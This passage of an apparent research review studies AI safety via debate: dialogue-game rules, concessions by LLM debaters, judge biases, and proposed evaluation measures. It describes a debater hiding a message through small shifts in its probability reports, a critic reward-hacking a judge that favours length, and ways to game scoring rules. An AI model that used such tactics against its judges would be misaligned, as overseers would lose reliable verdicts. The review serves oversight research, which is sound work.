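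The prompts also discouraged giving in by ranking moves by persuasiveness, with concessions and retractions at the bottom. In the setups with several prompts, the prompt that picked the final sentences used this ranking too. This is reasonable advice for a debater trying to win, but a model that followed it perfectly could never lose. GPT-4o labelled the students' moves, so a student who wrote "fair enough" to be polite might have lost by accident.

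Other research suggests that models do differ in how readily they give in. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. A model's readiness to give in can also depend on the point of view that a prompt gives it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether an argument would change someone's mind with its actual effect on people who read it, and found only slight agreement. All the models were more resistant to persuasion when they judged as outside observers. The study covered single arguments, not whole debates, but it suggests that a PERSUASIO debate could end differently if an observer decided when a model had lost.

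The formal score therefore can't distinguish a win by good argument from a win by the opponent's collapse. Because the transcripts are public, other researchers could check each losing concession for signs of collapse. Without that check, the ranking shows which debaters got the other side to concede, or at least avoided conceding first, so it seems wrong to call it "logical".

### People concede without changing their minds

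An earlier experiment suggests that human concessions can be misleading too. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) used a dialogue game called DE, which descends from Mackenzie's DC. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the game's rules in a prompt and had it debate people on topics those people chose, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

The original rules didn't work well because the model challenged people point by point, much as Prakken had feared, and the rules gave too little guidance on when to concede. The researchers limited its questions and added explicit rules for conceding. They then collected 28 debates between a person and this model, ten between a person and ordinary ChatGPT, and 13 between two models that both had the rules.

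Ten people conceded in the 28 debates, but only 11% of participants, about three people, said they had changed their position. Most of those who conceded therefore seem to have kept their original view, and some may just have wanted to stop. Under PERSUASIO, all ten debates that ended in a concession could have counted as formal wins for the model.

Only one of the ten people who debated ChatGPT conceded. We can't tell whether the rules caused the difference between the groups, because the groups were small and ChatGPT also had a different system prompt.

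Whether an audience knows that AI is involved also matters. De Wynter and Yuan played audio versions of the transcripts to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew. Fifteen listeners are too few for a precise estimate. But the published instructions for PERSUASIO's readers don't mention AI, so the models might have ranked lower if readers had known.

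### Can models judge the arguments?

de Wynter and Yuan also tested whether models could evaluate the debates. Five professional annotators picked out the arguments in every turn and scored them. Four models then did the same task with the same instructions: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the best agreement that any of them reached with the human scores, on a version of kappa that treats near misses as less serious.

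| Question about each argument | Best agreement with humans |
|---|---|
| Did the speaker give reasons? | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
| Are the reasons relevant? | 0.61 |
| Do the reasons support the claim? | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
| Did the speaker address the counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |

The human annotators agreed with each other at 0.86 on average. No model averaged more than 0.27.

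The models did worst at judging whether a speaker gave a reason and whether the speaker answered the other side, which both matter a great deal in a dialogue game. They often found no reasons where people had found some, and sometimes reported that a passage contained no argument at all. A program that made the same mistakes while checking concessions would miss the arguments that led to them, and so would report collapses that never happened.

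The models' verdicts often didn't follow from their own scores. On average, a model chose the debater it had given the most points as the winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people. The models almost never declared a draw, while people did so in 24% of debates. The models also chose the second speaker 62% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The second speaker was always an AI, so the models may favour text by other models, or just whoever speaks second.

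de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand the debates. The version that de Wynter and Yuan published in 2026 keeps this conclusion, saying that models can't show comprehension of argument quality or of whether supporting premises exist. But disagreeing with human annotators could have other causes. Two of the models often ignored the required output format, and all four are old by now. GPT-4o also agreed with the human verdict on the winner at 0.49, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.41. A model may be about as good as a person at picking a winner because people are not very good at it.

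Checking that a model gives the same labels on every run wouldn't solve the problem, because it can make the same mistake every time. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) found that models scored arguments more consistently than people did, but that their agreement with people varied widely across aspects of quality. Anyone who uses a model to fill in commitment stores needs to compare its labels with human ones for each type of move, especially the rare moves that end debates.

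### The right moves depend on the game

A score also depends on which moves the designer counts as good. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, studied how debaters respond to attacks on their character. They took 97 such attacks from US presidential debates and had five models write replies, either as generic debaters or while imitating the candidate. Human and AI raters sorted the replies into three types. A rebuttal denies the accusation with evidence, an undercutter argues that the accusation doesn't support the conclusion, and a counterattack attacks the accuser's character.

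| | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in the original debates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models imitating the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

Gajewska and colleagues see the shortage of counterattacks as a lack of competence and blame safety training, but they didn't compare models with and without such training. The models also differed a lot, with GPT-4.1 mini counterattacking in at most 3% of its replies and Gemini 3.0 Pro in about a quarter. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, since the AI raters agreed with the single human expert at a kappa of only 0.62 to 0.63.

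Whether counterattacks are good moves depends on the rules. In the game that Gajewska and colleagues define, an argument counts only if it stands up logically and its speaker is credible. A successful counterattack destroys the accuser's credibility, so the accusation fails even though no one has answered it. This may describe election debates well.

In a debate meant to inform a judge, the same move would often be a distraction. If one debater says that the other has invented test results before, the judge has a reason to check the coverage report. But if the judge can read the report, the accusation doesn't help show whether the login path is tested. A model that nearly always answers with evidence would score badly on human-likeness here but do well in an oversight debate.

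### Persuading by quantity

PERSUASIO doesn't explain why readers preferred the models, but a much larger set of experiments suggests one reason. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a political issue by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions who had helped choose the issues and prepared in advance.

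The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across the 13 groups in two of the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People also seemed largely unable to notice false claims, since their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong. The experiments don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limit also changed the length and speed of the messages. The AI's influence had faded from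 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

Saying more could have helped the models on PERSUASIO too. The platform limited the number of sentences per turn but not their length, and the two debaters that readers liked best could draw on a database of arguments. Robinson and colleagues don't compare the length of the debaters' turns, so this is a guess.

Formal scoring can be vulnerable to the same tactic. A debater facing 37 claims in six turns can't challenge them all, and the unchallenged ones count as "in", meaning they stand. Prakken's strict relevance test would help by limiting each turn to one attack, but a debater could still pack many premises into that attack, leaving the other side to find the weak one.

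## Does a debate that keeps the rules lead the judge to the truth?

A debater can follow a dialogue game's rules and still win with a false claim if nobody challenges it. The original proposal for oversight debate has a theorem that concerns truth more directly, but the theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake.

### True given the premises, or just true

Prakken's proofs connect the winner of a dialogue only to the premises that the players let stand. In the 2018 theorem by Irving and colleagues, the judge also checks something at the end. For example, Alice says that White can force a win in a board game within 40 moves, and Bob says that White can't. There are far too many possible games for a judge to examine, so Alice plays White and Bob plays Black until the game is over. The judge only needs to know the rules well enough to see who won. If White can force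 a win, a perfect Alice always has a move that keeps the win, and otherwise a perfect Bob always has a move that prevents it. The judge can therefore learn from one game between perfect players whether White can force a win, without examining the other possible games.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes how longer debates can settle harder problems. For some hard problems, a single statement is enough, because a person who can't find a solution can still check one. For others, the judge needs to know whether Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until a quick check settles the matter. If the judge's working time and the number of exchanges may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question), debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE,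 most of which are probably far too hard for the judge to solve alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of a transcript the judge has to inspect and finds that a small part can be enough.

The theorem doesn't depend on what the debaters accept, because the judge's check connects the debate to the facts. But the check has to be right. In the patch debate, the last statement might be that a certain line in a configuration file switches the login code off, and the judge could misread that line. The debaters also choose which line of argument to follow, so a judge who is right about 99% of random statements may still be wrong about the one a dishonest debater has steered towards.

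The debaters also have to be skilled. If Alice overlooks the winning move, she loses even though her answer is right, and the result shows only who played better. Prover-estimator debate lets a critic win without locating a flaw, but it still relies on a human judgement at the end.

Lechner and colleagues also doubt that the theorem describes the advantage AI systems have over people. They argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of extremely hard computational problems. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A theorem about how much computation a judge can check doesn't explain how debaters learn such things or whether debate training would teach them.

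### Learning from verdicts

Even when a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. To study this, Lechner and colleagues model debate as a series of rounds. In each round, a debater called the Proposer answers a yes-or-no question, another called the Responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept, and they never see the true answers.

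In one example, the question is the same in every round and the Proposer has two arguments to choose from. The strong argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the Responder says. The weak one leads the judge to whichever answer the Responder supports. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder opposes that answer, the judge rejects it and the Proposer tries something else. If the Responder agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer and the Proposer has no reason to change it in later rounds.

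A strategy is often judged by how many rounds it loses in the worst case. In this game, the worst case is that the Proposer has an irrefutable argument every time. The Responder then loses every round whatever it does, so agreeing counts as no worse than opposing, even though a Responder that wants to win should oppose. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the defeats that the Responder could have avoided, a measure they call regret. Under this measure, the Responder has to oppose weak arguments, and the Proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

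Even this measure can fail. In another example, opposed debaters with the lowest possible worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This seems less damaging than it sounds, because it shows only that the measure allows opposed debaters to learn badly, and they may still learn well. The example includes questions on which the Proposer will lose half the time even with the best strategy. A Proposer that keeps guessing on an easy question also loses half the time, so it counts as equally good in the worst case, although it could have avoided nearly all its mistakes by remembering the judge's previous verdict.

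The results about fallible judges matter more here, because they apply to cooperating debaters too. In one example with a perfect judge, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge gives an average of 100 wrong verdicts, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 150 mistakes on average. For some harder sets of questions, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the judge's wrong verdicts multiplied by the mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge.

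Ordinary learners who see the correct answer after each guess cope better with errors in their feedback. If some of those answers are wrong, the learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong answers. Debaters see only whether the judge accepted their argument. Lechner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult examples, so their numbers don't predict how a real judge's mistakes would affect training, but they show that the damage can be larger than the judge's error rate suggests.

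### Judges who miss the flaws

Human judges can go wrong even when a debate is orderly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, two models debated who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and were instructed to stick to it. Each described the scene, made its case and then gave a rebuttal. Every debate had to pass the quality rubric.

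The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgement. They used four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** changing where information appears, because people give too much weight to what they hear first.
- **Verbosity:** making the argument longer by adding another reason.
- **Fallacies:** using bad reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- **Jargon:** using professional language that adds no substance.

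Each technique was applied to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the other side in others. The four stories yielded 64 manipulated debates and four unmanipulated ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

The manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

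The design may have made the effect larger than it would be in a live debate. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the manipulated version. A live opponent could have pointed out that a straw man misrepresented its position. The study therefore shows that judges miss flaws when nobody points them out, but oversight debate relies on an opponent to do that.

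A dialogue game would help against some misleading techniques. If a debater used a straw man, the opponent's commitment store would show that the opponent never made the claim, and rules like those of DC can block a circular argument. But the rules don't prohibit jargon, extra length or exploiting first impressions.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker 59% of the time even when that speaker was wrong. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain some of this. But if judges do favour the first speaker, they will often disagree with Prakken's strict relevance rule, under which the last speaker is usually ahead.

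The researchers suggest remedies from work on courtroom judges, such as checklists and explicit criteria. A judge might have to assess the evidence, the logic and the answers to counterarguments before giving a verdict. The researchers didn't test these remedies. They found that people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but this doesn't show that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help.

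Similarly, the 30% of people who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else). The researchers asked about this after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A judge can reach the right verdict and still pick up an idea that a debater planted. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this could prove it in several ways. If this debater also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, it can choose the evidence that hints at this. It then wins with true statements and never has to defend the hint.

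The rules of a dialogue game don't seem to help here, because the debater's commitment store contains only what it said about the bridge. If the opponent replied that a storm caused the damage, the strict relevance rule would exclude the reply, since the bridge would be just as unsafe. Debaters as thorough as those in Fan and Toni's theorem would also give the other evidence, but a debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to.

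Holland and colleagues prove that an earlier debate protocol with cross-examination has a similar problem. One debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the opponent can stop the debate if it thinks a report is wrong. Both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. The first debater can use this tolerance to send a message by shifting each report slightly up or down. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect its chance of winning.

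The information revealed by the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the size of each shift, until it reaches a fixed share of what there is to learn. By this formula, a debater that halves the shifts needs four times as many rounds to send the same amount of information.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge the average error over a number of recent rounds. Under this rule, a debater that sends no message still wins at least 60% of the time when it is right, while one that shifts every report by more than a certain amount wins less than 1% of the time. Averaging over more rounds catches smaller shifts but makes more work for the judge. This doesn't seem to solve the problem with the bridge, because a debater that selects among true pieces of evidence can report each one accurately.

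The theorem measures how much a transcript reveals about the hidden subject. Its proof shows that checking each statement and the final verdict isn't enough to control what else a debate conveys. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the message, or that the message would be false, since maintenance may really have been neglected.

### Should the debaters compete?

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues preferred inquiry to persuasion for joint reasoning. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison for language models in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, likening competitive debate to Walton and Krabbe's persuasion dialogue and their own collaborative protocol to inquiry.

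Their explanation of why competition can fail comes from the economics of cheap talk, which studies messages that have no direct consequences for the sender. Suppose the judge expects the debaters' messages to be unrelated to the truth and ignores them. Neither debater can then gain by saying something different, so they may as well produce noise, and the judge is right to ignore it. In this worst-case equilibrium, the judge learns nothing from a competitive debate.

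The argument seems to hold only if the judge can't check what the debaters say. If a debater can point to a line in the coverage report that the judge can read, the debater arguing for the truth has a good reason to do so. The 2018 theorem relies on this kind of check.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as competitive debate, but their definitions favor collaboration. They evaluate competitive debate by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge and collaborative debate by the one that is best. They also define collaborative debaters as wanting to give the judge as much information as possible, a motive that a designer would have to create.

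Their experiments provide separate evidence. Pairs of models looked for mistakes in answers by GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues measured success with an F2 score, which penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. For GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the averages over ten runs were:

| Method | F2 score |
|---|---|
| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
| Better of the two models alone | 81.0 |
| Debate aimed at consensus | 82.1 |
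| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

Competition did badly, but collaboration was only 2.5 points better than using one model. Part of the gap between competition and collaboration comes from when the models debated. The collaborative protocol skipped the debate if both models gave the same answer at the start. In the competitive protocol, one model always had to argue that GPT-4's answer was fine, even if both had found a mistake in it. Letting competitive debaters skip the debate when they agreed at the start raised their scores, though not to the level of collaboration.

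The collaborative protocol also required debaters to support claims with exact quotations and look for weaknesses in their own arguments, so the shared goal may not explain all of the improvement. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters, not a weaker one.

### Agreement as an aid to a weak judge

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested cooperation between debaters, with weaker models as judges. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In standard debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depended, and after each turn could keep their own answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model (GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3 4B) then read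 the exchange and answered the question.

| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading each model's separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
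| First answer of the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Standard debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random, which would have been right half the time. Disagreement resolution did better, but on average it didn't beat the stronger model's first answer. A judge wouldn't normally know which model was stronger, so they couldn't have just used its answers instead. Still, when GPT-4o and Claude discussed their answers, the results were worse than Claude's first answers.

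The judge did very little to resolve disagreements. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that the models agreed on the wrong answer for more than a third of the questions, although one model had started with the right answer.

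Jiang and colleagues also report how often each model kept or changed its answer. We can use this to calculate how often it switched while the two still disagreed.

| Model | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave up its answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. This looks like collapse, but the rates don't show what arguments the models had heard, and a model with the right answer can face a strong argument for a wrong one. Kimi K2's switches depended much more on which model was right, and its pair did better after discussion than either model did alone.

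In one way, disagreement resolution is closer to a real persuasion dialogue than standard debate is, because the models can concede. Their reasons for conceding therefore matter, since a weak judge who accepts every agreement can't protect against models agreeing for bad reasons.

The advantage also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the debaters, disagreement resolution beat standard debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but standard debate was ahead by 2.8 and 3.7 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

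### The case for opponents

These comparisons leave out the situation oversight debate was designed for, where a model may be trying to mislead the judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But if one model is dishonest, a competitive debate at least rewards the other for exposing it. Two models that share a reward for agreeing could both do well by settling on a falsehood the judge can't detect.

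Jiang and colleagues also did not train their models to win debates. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments from 2024 in which the judge got better at finding the truth as the debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, the judge got worse as the single advocate became more skilled, but that AI judge believed the advocate about 90% of the time and so was very easy to exploit.

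In follow-up work, the team trained a better calibrated judge and fine-tuned a Llama model to debate. Debate was the only method in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debater became stronger. This is evidence against the worry that training debaters to win must make them more misleading. However, it covers only the skill that models had reached by 2024, and it is consistent with the cheap-talk argument, which concerns the worst case.

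Some newer results, such as those of Elasky and colleagues, also favour debate over consultancy. But Jiang and colleagues point out that most positive results come from experiments in which the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could. There, a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. Helping a judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning may be much harder.

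Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal, still works on this kind of oversight. In August 2026, he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

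This dispute affects how useful the theorems are, because they assume that people can supply good judges and good training, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can do so at all. Irving disagrees, but that doesn't mean he is confident that everything will go well. In an interview with the writer Tom Reed, he argued that governments should already be slowing the race towards superintelligence.

Irving also wrote in an online comment that oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have had too little statistical power to detect that problem. Irving hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets built to probe for obfuscated arguments. If Irving is right, even the favourable results don't show what a judge would do when an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find.

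## What would an evaluation built on these rules measure, and how could debaters game it?

Debaters can follow every rule and still mislead the judge, but an evaluator could use the rules to record how the debaters reached the result. The scheme below does this with seven measures built from the earlier definitions. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

### Seven measures for the patch debate

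Three versions of the patch debate all begin with moves P1 to O7. The opponent is ahead after O7 because the coverage report lists no test that runs the login path.

| Version | What happens after O7 |
|---|---|
| Productive | The proponent says that the login path is tested, and so the tests cover the changed code, since a newer coverage report lists a login test. The opponent retracts two statements: that the login path is untested and that the tests do not cover the changed code. It then concedes that the patch is safe. |
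| Bargaining | The opponent adds that the patch is unsafe since it doubles memory use. The proponent asks why we should think that it does, then offers to accept this if the opponent accepts that the tests cover the changed code. Both make the concession. |
| Collapsed | The proponent repeats that the patch is safe. The opponent says "good point", retracts its statement that the tests do not cover the changed code, and concedes that the patch is safe. |

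We can count burdens of proof by assuming that whoever first asserts a claim has to prove it if the other side disputes it, and that a claim and its denial count as one question.

| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Productive | Bargaining | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges answered | "Why" questions that got a reason or a retraction, out of those the other side had a turn to answer | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
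| Concessions without a reason | Concessions of a disputed claim that no undefeated argument supported, out of all concessions of disputed claims | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Conditional concessions | Offers to accept a claim in return for a concession | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unexplained retractions | Retractions, without explanation, of a statement whose support still stood, out of all retractions | 0 of 2 | None made | 1 of 1 |
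| Contradictions | Pairs of contradictory statements in one debater's commitment store | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Burdens met | Disputed claims that the responsible debater withdrew, or supported with an argument that still stood at the end, out of all disputed claims | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Relevant moves | Moves that changed who was ahead, out of all moves except the opening claim, concessions and retractions | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 6 |

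The collapsed debate does as well as the productive one on three of the seven measures, because the debaters answered each other properly until the opponent gave in. In the bargaining version, only the offer clearly shows that the debaters made a trade. Without it, an evaluator would see two unexplained concessions and might call the debate a collapse.

A single overall score would hide these differences. If we scored each row from 0 to 1 and took the average, the collapsed debate would get 0.60 and the bargaining debate 0.26, although in both the opponent gave up a point it was winning. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents and warn about such combined scores. For example, a system could make up for exaggerated conclusions by listing many junk alternatives. They recommend setting a few requirements that a record must pass before its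 other scores are added up, and always reporting the separate scores and any failed requirements with the total.

In the patch debate, such a requirement could be that nobody concedes a disputed claim without giving a reason. This would reject both bad versions. It would also reject a debate in which someone noticed their own mistake and conceded without explaining why, so it might be better to send debates that fail the requirement to a human reviewer than to discard them.

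The counts are also so small that one concession can change a measure from 0% to 100%. An evaluator should therefore report the counts and compare debaters only over many debates. The productive version would also get all the same scores if the proponent had invented the newer coverage report.

### What other standards add

Some existing standards apply to the rules of a dialogue rather than to a transcript. McBurney and Parsons, in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, list thirteen requirements for the rules that software agents follow when they talk to each other. For instance, the rules should treat participants equally or state where they don't, and should never leave everyone without a legal move. If one side always spoke last in an oversight debate, the rules would have to declare this advantage, which the seven measures wouldn't reveal.

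McBurney and Parsons also want a protocol to depend only on what participants say, since a clever enough agent can fake any mental state. This supports measuring commitments instead of beliefs. But a protocol could meet all thirteen requirements and still produce a collapsed debate. The requirement that the rules make a resolution easier to reach could even encourage collapse if a designer took agreement as proof of success.

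The closest match to the seven measures comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam. It describes an ideal "critical discussion" with ten rules for reasonable participants. For example, they must defend a claim when asked, attack only what the other side said, and avoid unclear language.

Another of the ten rules says that a debater whose defence fails must retract the claim, and one whose doubts have been answered must give them up. The seven measures penalise giving in too easily but not refusing to give in at all. If the opponent in the productive version had ignored the newer report and kept saying that the patch was unsafe, it would have made no bad concessions. An evaluator could fill this gap by also counting the points that a debater keeps defending after its last argument for them has failed.

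*A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (Visser, 2014) turns part of this theory into a dialogue game. The players begin with a list of statements they both accept. One player gives a single argument, and the other can question its premise or the step from the premise to the conclusion. A challenge to the premise fails if the premise is on the list; otherwise, the player who gave the argument has to retract it and loses.

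The list prevents endless demands for proof, but the game is too simple for most real debates. It allows no further argument once a premise is questioned, so in the patch debate the proponent would lose as soon as the opponent questioned whether the tests covered the changed code, unless both had accepted at the start that they did. The opponent couldn't give a counterargument either. Visser presents the game as a foundation for more complex versions, not as something worth playing in itself.

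Chang and Chang look at how the debate was set up. They think an exchange can carry weight as evidence only if it has four properties:

- **Role separation:** the proponent and the critic work in separate contexts, not in one continuous text.
- **Objective opposition:** the critic succeeds by finding faults, not by reaching agreement.
- **Epistemic diversity:** the participants don't all start with the same assumptions and ways of weighing evidence.
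- **External adjudication:** something other than the debaters' agreement settles the result.

These properties matter because two copies of one model could produce a perfect transcript while sharing the same blind spot. Chang and Chang say formal oversight debate has all four. That seems generous on diversity, since many experiments use the same model for both sides.

Chang and Chang also propose a measure of collapse, the warranted convergence ratio, which is the share of the total change in belief that happens in turns where the debate gains new, checked evidence. Suppose a group's confidence that a patch is safe rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in a turn with new evidence, then from 0.5 to 0.9 in a turn without any. The total change is 0.6 and 0.2 of it is warranted, so the ratio is one third. They treat the other two thirds as a measure of sycophancy.

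Unlike a count of concessions, this ratio can detect gradual changes. But it would classify someone as sycophantic for taking a few turns to accept a good argument. It also doesn't check whether the evidence supports the change, so a group that became more confident just after learning of a failed test would seem to have changed its mind for a good reason. Chang and Chang have specified tests for their scheme but haven't yet reported results.

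Bao and colleagues have a language model grade each reply from 1 to 10 on how precisely it rebuts a point, whether it uses evidence to explain the debater's position, and whether it adds something new. They instruct the grader to ignore whether the answer is correct, and to expect a debater who changes position to identify the error it corrected, which is very close to the test for concessions without a reason. A grade can give partial credit, but evaluators have less to check when they disagree about whether a reply deserves a 6 or an 8 than when they disagree about whether an argument was defeated.

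*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models help people think critically instead of giving them answers. Under its three proposed principles, a model should give arguments that fit the context, provide evidence for its claims, and keep the conversation open. In the prototype, four characters question the user's assumptions, attack arguments, offer other perspectives and point out fallacies. In one sample conversation, a child who wants a new smartphone because all their friends have one learns that this is an appeal to popularity.

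Musi and colleagues give sample conversations but no measurements. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, tested a version on 1,250 yes-or-no questions about law and logic. One GPT-5-mini agent answered each question and then discussed its answer with the four parrot characters, all played by a second agent. This method didn't perform significantly better than a single model. When the two gave different answers, the method with the parrots was right 42.6% of the time, so the single model was right more often.

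Musi and colleagues wanted to improve people's thinking, but no person took part here, so this isn't quite a test of their original idea. It does show that a conversation can be full of criticism without improving the answers. The seven measures are also limited, because they describe how the debaters behaved and not what a judge or user learned from it.

### How to score well and argue badly

Training can quickly expose weaknesses in a scoring system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early experiments, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic's replies became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem.

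Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting the length of critiques, and limits of up to 150 words worked well. Debate training then reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic, and kept the judge reliable for longer. But the limit prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. That critic was trying to win the judge's vote, and a debater trained to maximise the seven measures instead would probably find other shortcuts.

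An opponent could game the evaluation by only ever asking "why?" It would get a perfect score because it would have no burden of proof to meet, would never contradict itself or make a bad concession, and would make only relevant moves.

A designer could limit the number of challenges or require a reason for each one. Both rules would handicap an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument. The debater could run out of challenges before finding the mistake, or have no reason to question one step more than another. The remedy Prakken mentions, a body of knowledge that neither side may dispute, would do less harm as long as that knowledge contains no errors.

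**Filler reasons.** A debater can give a reason for every concession, relevant or not, and pad its case with extra claims. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) uses a score that can reward such padding. By default, the strength of an agent's main position is the average strength of its *n* supporting claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1). One claim with a strength of 0.9 gives a score of 0.45. If the agent adds three weaker claims at 0.6 each, the average falls to 0.675 but the score rises to 0.54. The system also shows agents how much they would gain by adding a claim.

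It also doesn't allow a claim to be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on, which makes it harder to build an impressive claim on a bad premise. But if a debater lists one strong piece of evidence for a claim and one modest piece, the modest piece limits how strong the claim can be. The debater would do better to leave it out, even though an honest account would include both.

To counter gaming through concessions, a reader has to check each reason against the debater's own earlier objections. The reader needs to understand the argument, because automatic labels are still unreliable.

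A debater could keep its commitment store consistent by making only vague claims, which commit it to very little. For example, "the patch is broadly fit for release" is much harder to contradict than "the tests cover the changed code". Requiring claims specific enough to be false would help, as would questioning a copy of the debater about what it meant. But a debater that is honestly unsure might then have to sound more certain than it is. Letting it state a probability would avoid this, although a claim that the patch is 60% likely to be safe is also hard to refute.

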